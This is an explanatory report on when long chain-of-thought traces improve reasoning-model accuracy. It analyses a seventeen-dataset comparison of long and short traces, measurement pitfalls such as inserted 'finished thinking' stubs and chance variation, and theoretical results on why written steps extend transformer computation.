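# Where extended chain-of-thought helps reasoning models, and where it does not

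## What an extended chain of thought is and how its effect is measured

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models, known as reasoning models, to write long chains of thought. The text before the answer is called the trace, and it can run from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Long traces take more time and money to generate, and they help more on some tasks than on others. In *Long or short CoT?*, Zhang, Xiao and Cao (2025) found large improvements on mathematics and exam questions and marginal ones on most other tasks. Researchers disagree about the reason, partly because they measure the effect differently.

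### Answering directly and answering after a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token it runs one fixed computation, a forward pass, over all the text so far, and the result is a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and the next pass begins. In the notation of Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, a response r to a question q has the probability

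p(r | q) = p(r₁ | q) × p(r₂ | r₁, q) × p(r₃ | r₁, r₂, q) × …

If the whole response is the number 408, the model has only a pass or two in which to get from the question to the answer. With a trace, generation has two stages. The model first produces a trace c from the question, then a response from the question and the trace together:

c ~ p(· | q), then r ~ p(· | c, q)

A model uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, whether or not it writes a chain of thought. But when it writes one, it runs many more passes before answering, and each later pass can use the intermediate results already in the text. For example, a model computing 17 × 24 that has already written 340 and 68 only has to add them. Errors also carry forward. If the model writes 17 × 4 = 58, it will probably answer 398 instead of 408.

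A response without a trace can still contain a worked solution before the final line, as Kim and colleagues point out. The strictest form of direct answering prevents the model from writing any steps first. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each option a label such as A or B, end the prompt where the answer would start, and read the probabilities of the labels after a single forward pass. This method only works when the options are known beforehand.

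### From a prompt to an effort setting

The first chains of thought came from prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a new question, without retraining the model. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

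Reasoning models write out their working without being shown examples, because of how they were trained. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, traces them to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released about four months later along with its training recipe. The recipe uses verifiable rewards, meaning that the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem and a program checks the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the kind of output that earned a 1 more likely. DeepSeek did not score the working itself, yet the model learned to write explanations, revisit earlier steps and correct its own mistakes. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) distinguishes long chains of thought, which revisit earlier steps and explore alternatives, from short ones, which go straight from one step to the next.

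DeepSeek also trained smaller open models, built on the Qwen and Llama families, to imitate R1's traces. Much of the controlled evidence comes from these "distilled" models, since anyone can download them and edit a trace halfway through. Hybrid models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, followed in 2025. With these, the user can switch the trace on or off without changing the weights.

Most commercial models of 2026 let users choose a level of reasoning effort. OpenAI lists levels from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, lists levels from "low" to "max"; thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but users can still disable it in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Google's *Thinking* lists similar levels for Gemini and notes that thinking cannot be turned off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An outside researcher therefore cannot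 compare OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest public model with thinking on and off. The closest available comparison is between low and high effort, which is one reason so much of the argument still relies on older open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### What each comparison isolates

The simplest way to vary reasoning is to change the prompt, so that one version of the question asks for steps and the other asks for only the answer. The weights stay fixed, but the wording changes, and the method works only if the model follows the instruction. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models often reason even when told to skip straight to the answer. Prompts do allow some precise controls, and Wei and colleagues used two. In one, the model wrote only dots before its answer, to test whether extra tokens help by themselves. In the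 other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the prompt merely helps the model recall relevant knowledge. Both versions scored about the same as no chain of thought.

Comparing a hybrid model's answers with thinking on and off also holds the weights fixed, and in this case both modes have been trained. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's team took a model that already wrote traces and trained it further on some examples with a trace and some with an empty one. When the user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty trace and the model continues from it. The measured difference is therefore close to what a user gains or loses by turning thinking on or off.

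Models can still write out reasoning in their answers when thinking is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a separate model judge the thinking-off answers of three Qwen3 models to mathematics and science questions. The judge found written reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of them. Google similarly warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers can contain reasoning-style text even with a thinking budget of zero.

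When a model has no switch for turning off its thinking, researchers write the trace themselves. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, inserted the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed the trace, and let the model continue with its solution. Zhang and colleagues used the same method. It works almost the same way as Qwen3's switch, but the training differs. R1's distilled models learned from full traces, so a weak answer after a one-line trace may partly reflect an unfamiliar format. A gain measured this way could therefore overstate how much the full trace contributes.

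The stub may also shorten the work only slightly. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model in Zhang and colleagues' tests wrote an average of 11,806 tokens after the stub, compared with 13,142 with its own trace. On trivia, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 7 tokens after the stub. Both comparisons are described as long against short, but the AIME one is between two long workings and the trivia one is between a long working and a bare answer. Gains are therefore hard to interpret unless the token counts are reported with them.

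A forced token budget varies the amount of reasoning by degrees. When the output reaches the limit, software closes the trace and adds a cue such as "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. Lin and colleagues cut the same trace at several lengths, so any difference in accuracy comes from the extra text. This tests long arguments that were interrupted rather than arguments planned to be short. A plain cap on output is a worse test. Google explains in *Gemini thinking* that its cap doesn't change how much thinking the model allocates and can return a truncated or empty response. If those responses are marked wrong, the score partly reflects how often the model reached the cap.

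Effort settings are looser than any of these. Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. It affects the final text and tool use as well as the trace, and at low levels the model may skip thinking on simple problems. Comparing low and high effort shows what a customer gets for the extra cost, but it does not isolate the effect of the trace. The number of thinking tokens at a given setting also varies by question, because the models adjust it themselves.

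Some studies compare a reasoning model with a separate model that never learned to write traces, so their results also reflect every other difference between the two. Figures from Wang and colleagues show how large those other effects can be. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 percent with thinking on and 82.9 percent with thinking off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the previous generation, scored 59.9 percent. Reasoning appears to add 33 points if the baseline is the older model, but 10 if it is Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The other 23 points must come from newer training, a slightly larger model and the steps that Qwen3-8B still writes in its visible answer when thinking is off. Because of those steps, the 10-point difference is probably an underestimate of the effect of reasoning.

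Wang and colleagues also tried a fairer version of the two-model comparison. They trained copies of one starting model on 80,000 examples each, one copy with traces and another without, which removed differences in age and size. This comparison still cannot separate the benefit of writing a trace at test time from what the model learned from traces during training, which requires a comparison within one model.

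### The kinds of task

Zhang and colleagues sort their test sets by what they require of a model. Five of their categories matter most here, and a sixth covers social situations. The mathematics question below appears in Wei and colleagues' paper, and the others are invented.

| Type | What the question demands | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A result reached by calculation | How many keystrokes does it take to type the numbers from 1 to 500? (1,392) |
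| Knowledge | An exam answer in a science or another academic subject | Two healthy parents each carry one copy of a recessive disease gene. How likely is their child to have the disease? (1 in 4) |
| Fact | One item from memory | Who directed *Jaws*? (Steven Spielberg) |
| Sentiment | The attitude a text expresses | Is this film review positive or negative: "Two hours I will never get back"? (negative) |
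| Creative | A match of style, theme or taste | A viewer loved *Alien* and *The Thing*. Which suits them best: *Grease*, *Predator*, *Babe* or *Notting Hill*? (*Predator*) |

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing questions that need a reasoning step from questions that need only a remembered fact. To answer the genetics question, the model must remember that the disease requires two copies of the gene, then multiply one half by one half. The question about *Jaws* only requires recalling the director's name. If the model must answer closed-book, without search or documents, it can recall the name only if it is stored in its weights. Facts stored this way are called parametric knowledge.

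The categories overlap. A history question in an exam set may require only recalling a date, and a trivia question with four options can sometimes be answered by elimination. Zhang and colleagues classify whole datasets rather than individual questions, so a gain on "knowledge" is an average over questions that need calculation, inference or only memory.

The creative category has two datasets, in which the model picks a poem or a film from a list rather than writing one. Studies of creative writing rely on ratings instead of accuracy, because a short story has no answer key.

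### The gain and its two components

The gain is accuracy with the long trace minus accuracy with the short one, in percentage points. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, with one scored answer per question. Some studies instead report pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. When both modes answer the same questions, each question falls into one of four cells: both modes right, only the long trace right, only the short trace right, or neither right. Three invented tasks of 100 questions each show how these cells determine the gain.

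| Task | Both right | Only long right | Only short right | Neither right | Accuracy, long | Accuracy, short | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 18 | 4 | 23 | 73 | 59 | +14 |

Accuracy with the long trace is "both right" plus "only long right". Accuracy with the short one is "both right" plus "only short right". The questions that both modes get right cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

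gain = share only long right − share only short right

Tasks A and B both have a gain of zero, but the trace has little effect on task A, while on task B it corrects 16 answers and makes 16 others wrong. Choosing the better mode for each question in advance would raise the task B score from 71 to 87. Task C has a positive gain even though the trace makes 4 answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues publish the four cells for their mathematics and knowledge sets, but many papers report only the two accuracies, which aren't enough to recover the cells.

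Some answers change by chance. Models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same question in the same mode can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question in a set correctly in either mode. On average, a quarter of the questions will look repaired by the trace and a quarter will look damaged by it, even though it made no difference. To tell real repairs and damage from this noise, an experimenter has to run each mode several times and check how often answers change within a mode.

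Changed answers also limit how precisely a test can measure the gain. If a test has n questions, of which a share b are answered correctly only with the long trace and a share c only with the short one, the standard error of the gain is √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n). This is 1.4 points for task A and 5.7 for task B. The result on task A therefore nearly rules out a true gain of 10 points, while the result on task B is still compatible with one. Small test sets make the measurement less precise. The 2025 AIME set has 30 questions, so a single changed answer moves the gain by more than 3 points.

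## Long and short reasoning compared on seventeen datasets

Zhang, Xiao and Cao tested five open models on seventeen datasets, about 29,900 questions in all, with both long and short reasoning traces. The datasets included mathematics, trivia, film reviews and poems, all tested in roughly the same way, so the results can be compared across types of task.

Four of the five models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three into Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and one into a Llama model with 8 billion. The fifth is the hybrid model Qwen3-8B. In the long condition, the model wrote its own reasoning trace, usually after an instruction to think step by step. In the short condition, the researchers usually told the model to answer directly, and they limited the trace to the single sentence that Ma and colleagues had used.

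In one question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, someone pours hot tea into a pitcher of ice, and the model has to choose the direction in which heat flows. With the short trace, the 7B model wrote only that the answer was A, from the ice to the tea. With the long trace, it wrote that heat moves from a hotter object to a colder one and chose correctly.

Zhang, Xiao and Cao conclude that long traces generally improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that the improvement is often small for the number of tokens it takes. They also find that short traces do better when the token budget is tight, and they trained a model to choose between the two.

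### Gains by type of task

The averages below are this report's own calculations from the accuracies in the study's appendix, with each dataset and each model weighted equally. The last column is the average number of tokens the long condition added.

| Type | Datasets | Gain, all five models | Gain, 14B and 32B | Gain, three smaller models | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 18.6 | 3,253 |
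| Knowledge | 4 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 1,463 |
| Sentiment | 2 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 310 |
| Fact | 4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 723 |
| Social | 1 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 4.5 | 487 |
| Creative | 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 722 |

Mathematics has the largest gain by a wide margin. Its lead depends somewhat on the weighting, because the two smallest datasets, with 40 and 30 questions, have the largest gains. If every question counted equally, the gain would be 9.3 points for mathematics and 4.7 for knowledge.

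Surprisingly, long reasoning raises scores on sentiment almost as much as on knowledge. For the two larger models, the gain is 2.9 points on sentiment and 1.2 on knowledge. The three smaller models account for about nine tenths of the total knowledge gain, partly because the larger models had little left to gain on two of the four knowledge sets. With the short trace, they already scored between 93 and 94 percent on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

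Average scores were higher with long traces than with short ones in 77 of the 85 model-dataset pairs. Seven of the eight drops were 1.3 points or less, and the other was a 6-point drop for the 7B model on film recommendations.

The token counts complicate the conclusion about marginal benefits. Sentiment traces were short, so the gain was about 14 points per thousand extra tokens, compared with 4 in mathematics, 3.7 in trivia and 1.6 in the creative tasks. By this measure, trivia is nearly as good a use of tokens as mathematics. The measure is crude, since we can't expect another thousand tokens to add another 14 points on film reviews, but it does show that a small gain can be large relative to the tokens used.

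### Easy and difficult datasets

Averages by type hide differences between datasets, so the next table gives the five models' mean accuracy on each dataset. The last column divides the gain by the error rate in the short condition, which gives the net proportional reduction in errors.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Short | Long | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | 86.1 | 93.8 | 7.7 | 56% |
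| MATH-500 | Competition problems | 500 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 12.6 | 62% |
| AMC23 | American competition | 40 | 74.5 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 63% |
| AIME25 | Harder competition | 30 | 27.8 | 43.7 | 16.0 | 22% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 3.1 | 28% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 4.7 | 32% |
| MMLU | Many academic subjects | 9,000 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 5.1 | 21% |
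| GPQA | Graduate science | 198 | 46.7 | 53.9 | 7.1 | 13% |
| Open-hobby | Trivia | 1,242 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 3.5 | 11% |
| Open-movie | Trivia | 4,313 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 2.0 | 4% |
| Open-rated | Trivia | 2,185 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Open-for-kids | Trivia | 754 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 2.5 | 6% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 1,954 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 2.6 | 9% |
| SST2 | Film reviews, two classes | 1,821 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 4.0 | 30% |
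| SST5 | Film reviews, five classes | 2,210 | 38.1 | 42.7 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Poetry | Choosing a poem | 552 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 1.2 | 4% |
| MovieRec | Choosing a film | 250 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 1.1 | 2% |

The gain in percentage points mostly grows with difficulty. It doubles from GSM8K to AMC23 and more than doubles from ARC-Easy to GPQA. This is partly because a model that already scores 86 percent cannot gain 16 points. However, long traces removed a smaller proportion of the errors on some harder datasets. They removed more than half on the three easier mathematics sets but less than a quarter on AIME25, and the proportion removed on GPQA was half that on ARC-Easy.

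Difficulty alone does not predict the gain from a long trace. Film trivia is harder for these models than AMC23 or MMLU, yet the long trace removed only 4 percent of the errors. On SST2, where a model only has to label a review positive or negative, it removed 30 percent, about as much as on the ARC sets.

The accuracies also limit how many answers can have changed in each direction. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 73.4 percent with short traces and 92.4 percent with long ones. It got only 7.6 percent of the questions wrong with long traces, so at most 7.6 percent can have changed from right to wrong. Between 19.0 and 26.6 percent must then have changed from wrong to right, so most of the changes were corrections.

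On AIME25, the long trace could have spoiled many more correct answers. The 7B model rose from 20.5 to 40.6 percent, a gain of about the same size, but the long trace could have spoiled anywhere from none to 20.5 percent of the answers. The possible range is wider still for the 32B model, which rose from 50.1 to 55.5 percent. The long trace may have corrected 5.4 percent of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 49.9 percent and spoiled 44.5 percent. The second extreme is very unlikely, but a net gain of 5 points on a hard test could still include many changes in both directions.

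### Model size and the length of the short answer

The two larger models gained less than the smaller ones on every type of task. This may be because many of the larger models' "short" answers were not short, judging by their token counts, rather than because large models have less need of a trace.

| Model | AIME25 tokens, short and long | AIME25 gain | GPQA tokens, short and long | GPQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
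| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 11,806 and 13,142 | 5.4 | 2,627 and 4,932 | 4.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 9,451 and 10,945 | 6.2 | 3,342 and 5,797 | 2.0 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7,782 and 14,617 | 20.1 | 643 and 7,213 | 11.4 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 5,735 and 14,262 | 20.0 | 4,275 and 6,782 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,495 and 13,082 | 28.1 | 517 and 6,436 | 14.8 |

The GPQA results help separate the effect of model size from that of response length. The distilled Llama model is small, but it produced 4,275 tokens in the short condition and gained 3.2 points, similar to the 14B and 32B models. The two models that produced only 500 to 650 tokens in the short condition gained 11 and 15 points. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because on AMC23 the same Llama model gained 23.5 points even though it produced 3,217 tokens in the short condition, about half the 6,552 it produced in the long one.

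On AIME25, the 32B model scored 50.1 percent in the short condition, about the same as the 49.6 percent that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for this distilled model with its full trace. When Ma and colleagues used the same sentence with the same model, its output shrank by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1 on datasets that included AIME25 and AMC23. In Zhang, Xiao and Cao's test, the output shrank by a factor of 1.1 on AIME25 and 1.2 on AMC23. Something other than the sentence must explain the difference, perhaps the instructions or the sampling settings.

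*When to Continue Thinking* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of the smaller R1 distillations, also found that models sometimes resume their reasoning after this sentence. They did so in 42.6 percent of samples on the 2024 AIME, 22.2 percent on AMC 2023 and 9.4 percent on MATH-500. Discarding those samples lowered the share of 2024 AIME problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 73 to 47 percent, partly because it left fewer attempts. The models tended to resume most often on the hardest problems, where a true direct answer would be most likely to fail. The gains on hard mathematics therefore probably underestimate what reasoning contributes.

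The same problem affects the easier tasks, though less. On trivia, the 14B model averaged 365 tokens in the short condition and 635 in the long one, and gained 0.4 points. The 32B model averaged 177 and 680 tokens and gained 3.5 points, slightly more than the 7B model. On SST2, the 14B model averaged 255 and 305 tokens, so its gain of 0.6 points is almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps with sentiment. The 32B model averaged 103 and 301 tokens and gained 3.5 points.

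Models trained to answer both with and without thinking offer a better test of how size affects the gain from thinking. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows that thinking raised Qwen3-32B from 20.2 to 72.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, from 54.6 to 68.4 on GPQA and from 88.6 to 97.2 on MATH-500. On the same tests, the flagship model, with 235 billion parameters, went from 24.7 to 81.5, from 62.9 to 71.1 and from 91.2 to 98.0. The larger model gained less on GPQA and MATH-500, where it started higher, but more on the AIME, where both models scored below 25 percent without thinking. So the claim that larger models gain less does not hold for hard mathematics, at least within this family.

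In newer models, too, the gain from thinking depends on how long the answers are without it. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on five mathematics, science and programming sets. Without thinking, gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on average, and thinking raised their scores by 11.9 and 24.5 points. The other four wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 tokens without thinking, and their changes ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 3.7. Kimi-K2.5, the largest model at 1.1 trillion parameters, gained 1.6 points.

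The averages printed for Qwen3.5-9B are 10 points below the actual averages of its five scores in both modes, so the difference between the modes is unaffected. The individual scores are more informative. On the 2025 AIME, the model generated 12,800 tokens per problem and scored 53.3 percent with thinking off, compared with 23,100 tokens and 70.0 percent with thinking on. On MATH-500, it did slightly worse with thinking on, scoring 85.0 percent compared with 86.8 percent with thinking off.

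### Different instructions for the two conditions

Zhang, Xiao and Cao changed the wording of most questions as well as the trace. In the long version of their mathematics example, they asked the model to think step by step and box the final answer. In the short version, they asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process" and did not mention a box. If the scoring program looked for a box, it could have missed some correct short answers. The models also did not always follow the instruction to answer directly. In an example about seating people at a round table, the 7B model still wrote out a worked solution, and got it wrong.

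Qwen3-8B's results on MATH-500 give some idea of how much the set-up matters. Long reasoning raised its score by 18 points in Zhang, Xiao and Cao's test, but by only 10 in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used the built-in switch. The scores with a full trace were almost identical, so the difference comes from the short condition. The model scored only 74.5 percent in Zhang, Xiao and Cao's version, which used the inserted sentence and the instruction to answer directly.

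This is likely because the built-in switch leaves the model freer to reason in its answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports an average output length of 1,044 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with thinking off. The average in Zhang, Xiao and Cao's short condition was 703 tokens. The 18 points are therefore probably closer to the value of the reasoning itself.

The 7B distillation shows a similar gap. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues measured gains of 11.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.9 on GSM8K with the inserted sentence, compared with 19.0 and 11.2 in the seventeen-dataset study. They had first trained the model further on mathematics, which may explain some of the difference.

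The sentiment comparison is better controlled in this respect. In the published example, both conditions use the same request, to rate a review from 0 to 4, and only the inserted trace differs. The short trace led to the right rating in that example and the long one to the wrong rating, but all five models did better on average with the long trace on both review sets.

### Chance variation and the creative tasks

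The competition sets have so few questions that chance could easily produce gains of this size in a single run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the scores of nine models, each run with 20 random seeds. The largest were on the 2024 AIME and AMC 2023. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the 7B distillation scored 35.0 percent on the 2025 AIME with one seed and 45.0 with another.

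Zhang, Xiao and Cao's scores must be averages over many runs, because a score of 50.1 percent on 30 questions is possible only with at least 23 runs. Averaging over 23 runs would reduce a standard deviation of 15 points to about 3. The smaller models' gains of 20 points or more on AIME25 are therefore very unlikely to come from random sampling, but the 32B model's gain of 5.4 points is less certain. More runs also don't increase the number of problems, and another year's 30 might give a different gain.

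The scores with long reasoning mostly agree with measurements elsewhere, but the 7B model scored only 47.7 percent on GPQA, whereas *Evaluation is All You Need* reports 51.0 to 58.6 percent depending on the seed. The study may therefore understate how much long reasoning helps this model on knowledge questions.

The creative results rest on much less evidence. The two datasets have 802 questions in total, and the 1.1-point average combines gains and losses. On poetry, the Llama model gained 6.2 points while the 14B model lost 1.3. On film recommendations, the Llama model gained 5.8 points and the 14B model gained 4.4, but the 7B model fell from 47.0 to 41.0 percent.

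That 6-point fall is the largest in the study, but it could be due to chance rather than overthinking. It amounts to about 15 questions out of 250. All ten film scores are multiples of 0.2, which is what two runs would give, so they were averaged over far fewer runs than the AIME scores. If the model's right answers in the two conditions were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points for a single run. A chance fall of this size is also more likely to appear among 85 comparisons than in a single one.

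Even a precise result on these sets would not show whether reasoning helps a model write, because the tasks don't require it to produce anything original. A model can choose the right poem by recognising a style, or the right film from patterns in which films the same people tend to like.

Zhang, Xiao and Cao say that the long traces on these tasks tend to be repetitive and explain too much. The 7B model's film traces fit that description, averaging 1,959 tokens, about twice as many as any other model's. But they don't report how often the traces repeat, so it is impossible to tell whether repetition caused wrong answers or the model wrote more about unfamiliar films.

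## The view that reasoning helps where there are steps to carry out

One explanation of these results is that a trace works as scratch paper, so it helps when a problem has intermediate results to write down and reuse. People who hold this view expect large gains in calculation, formal logic and other symbol manipulation, and small ones everywhere else. A model asked who directed *Jaws* has nothing to work out, so a trace should not help it.

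### Evidence from prompted models

The main evidence predates most reasoning models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct-answer prompts, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models scored 56.8 percent with it and 56.1 percent without it. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point difference as a success because chain of thought used more computation, and combining the answers from several direct prompts might have done as well with the same amount.

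"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system. For 12 × 4, that system is arithmetic. A question about where on a river someone could catch water in a cup has no such translation, though answering it takes some reasoning. Murder mysteries fall in between. The rule that the murderer had a motive, the means and an opportunity is formal, but deciding who had a motive takes common sense.

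Averages across papers mix different models, prompts and scoring methods, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, scores were about the same with or without it.

Chain-of-thought did produce some gains outside mathematics and symbolic tasks. Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, common sense or looser kinds of reasoning, giving 182 comparisons across the 14 models. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of them, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Two broad exam sets, MMLU and MMLU Pro, account for 26 of the 59, and Sprague and colleagues attribute those mainly to questions that involve mathematics. Another 16 or so come from StrategyQA and MuSR, which were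 designed to require several steps. The rest are scattered over other datasets and models, with no obvious symbolic content to explain them.

A question can also take several steps without benefiting from chain of thought. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine several facts, and chain of thought brought no overall improvement on them. Sprague and colleagues suggest that a trace helps only when the steps take a lot of computation and tracking. Looking up one fact and then another takes little of either.

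### Planning and execution

To test this, they divided the work on a problem into two stages. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution computes the answer from it. In one of their examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20 percent. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution is doing the division, which gives 40.

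They compared five settings on two sets of school word problems and two sets of logic problems. The plan was a Python program for the word problems and a list of logical formulas for the logic problems.

| Setting | Plan | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None in writing | The model answers at once |
| Chain of thought | Part of the model's working | The model works in steps |
| Plan, then direct answer | The model writes a program or formulas | The model answers at once |
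| Plan, then chain of thought | The model writes a program or formulas | The model works in steps |
| Plan, then tool | The model writes a program or formulas | A Python interpreter or theorem prover runs the plan |

For many models and datasets, a written plan alone did not bring most of the gain from reasoning. Models had to work through the plan in steps to score well, especially on mathematics. This is fairly strong evidence that planning is not the main difficulty, because a program already breaks the problem into steps, and models given one often could not produce its output without writing out the intermediate values.

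The external tool did better still in most settings, even though Sprague and colleagues marked an answer wrong, or guessed at random if the question was multiple choice, when the model wrote a plan that the tool couldn't read. The tool has an advantage because it executes each operation exactly, while a language model predicts the result and can make an error at every step. One set of word problems used larger numbers than the original GSM8K, which makes such errors more likely. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver.

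### The round-table problem

A trace can also affect the plan, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The task is to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together and rotations count as the same. The usual method treats the three friends as one block, which makes six units with the other five people. These units can go around the table in 5! = 120 ways, since the first unit's position makes no difference, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within their block. The answer is 120 × 6 = 720.

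With the short trace, the 7B model chose the same method but counted six other people instead of five. That gave it seven units and 6! = 720 arrangements, which it multiplied by 6 to get 4,320. The intermediate value of 720 matched the correct answer only by coincidence.

With the long trace, the same model counted six units and reached 720. It then checked the result by fixing the block in one place and seating the other five people around it, and by trying a smaller case with four people, two of whom want to sit together. The method gives 4 seatings for that case, and the model listed all four. Neither check changed the answer, because the first count was already right. But the smaller case could have exposed the short answer's mistake, since the same miscount with four people gives 3! × 2 = 12.

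In Sprague and colleagues' terms, the short answer made a planning error, but its arithmetic was correct. A Python interpreter would also have returned 4,320 for 6! × 3!, so using one would not have helped. A trace may therefore be useful for more than execution, though a single pair of answers can't show how often.

The problem also doesn't require a long trace. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes a version of the same 7B model that was trained further to decide when to skip thinking. This version skipped the trace on this problem and gave a correct worked solution in 297 tokens, whereas the original model spent about 9,000 tokens on thinking. The correct solution has the same steps as the wrong one but uses the right number of people.

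### Why writing steps adds computing power

The scratch-paper view also has a mathematical basis. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, using the results of the layer below. If one operation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer question lets the model do more operations in parallel, but not a longer series of dependent operations.

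Suppose a prompt lists many shuffles of five cups and asks where the cups end up. A network can save time by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. According to a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle avoids this problem, because each written order becomes part of the input to the next pass, which has to apply only one more shuffle.

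*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this. If a circuit of T logic gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing T steps. In the proof, the transformer computes one gate per step. It looks up the gate's inputs in the text so far, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result for later steps to use. The argument also accounts for the result of the control experiment in which Wei and colleagues had a model write only dots, since dots add tokens but carry no intermediate results.

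Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on four tasks. Some networks learned to write the intermediate results before answering. Others were trained with the same intermediate results but could not write them down and use them, to test whether the extra training information was enough to explain the benefit. On a version of the cup problem, networks that did not write steps mostly scored about 20 percent, which is chance with five options, while networks that wrote steps could learn the task with very few layers. Writing steps gave a similar advantage on the two other tasks that seem to require operations in sequence. The fourth task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which a network can do largely in parallel. Shallow networks could handle inputs of reasonable length on this task without writing steps, although writing them still helped on long inputs.

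How much a trace adds depends on its length relative to the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed this for an input of n tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of n, the model gains little, and they could not name a concrete problem that it newly solves. With about n steps, it can simulate any machine that reads the input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the number of steps grows as some power of n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For a 1,000-token question, ignoring constant factors, these lengths are about 10 steps, 1,000 steps and, if the power is two, a million steps.

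The central result for school mathematics is in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which proves that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve equations if it writes out the steps. To give the answers directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would need a size that grows faster than any power of the input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still show that transformers without a chain of thought can compute no more than fixed-depth circuits can, while those with an unlimited chain can simulate any computer program.

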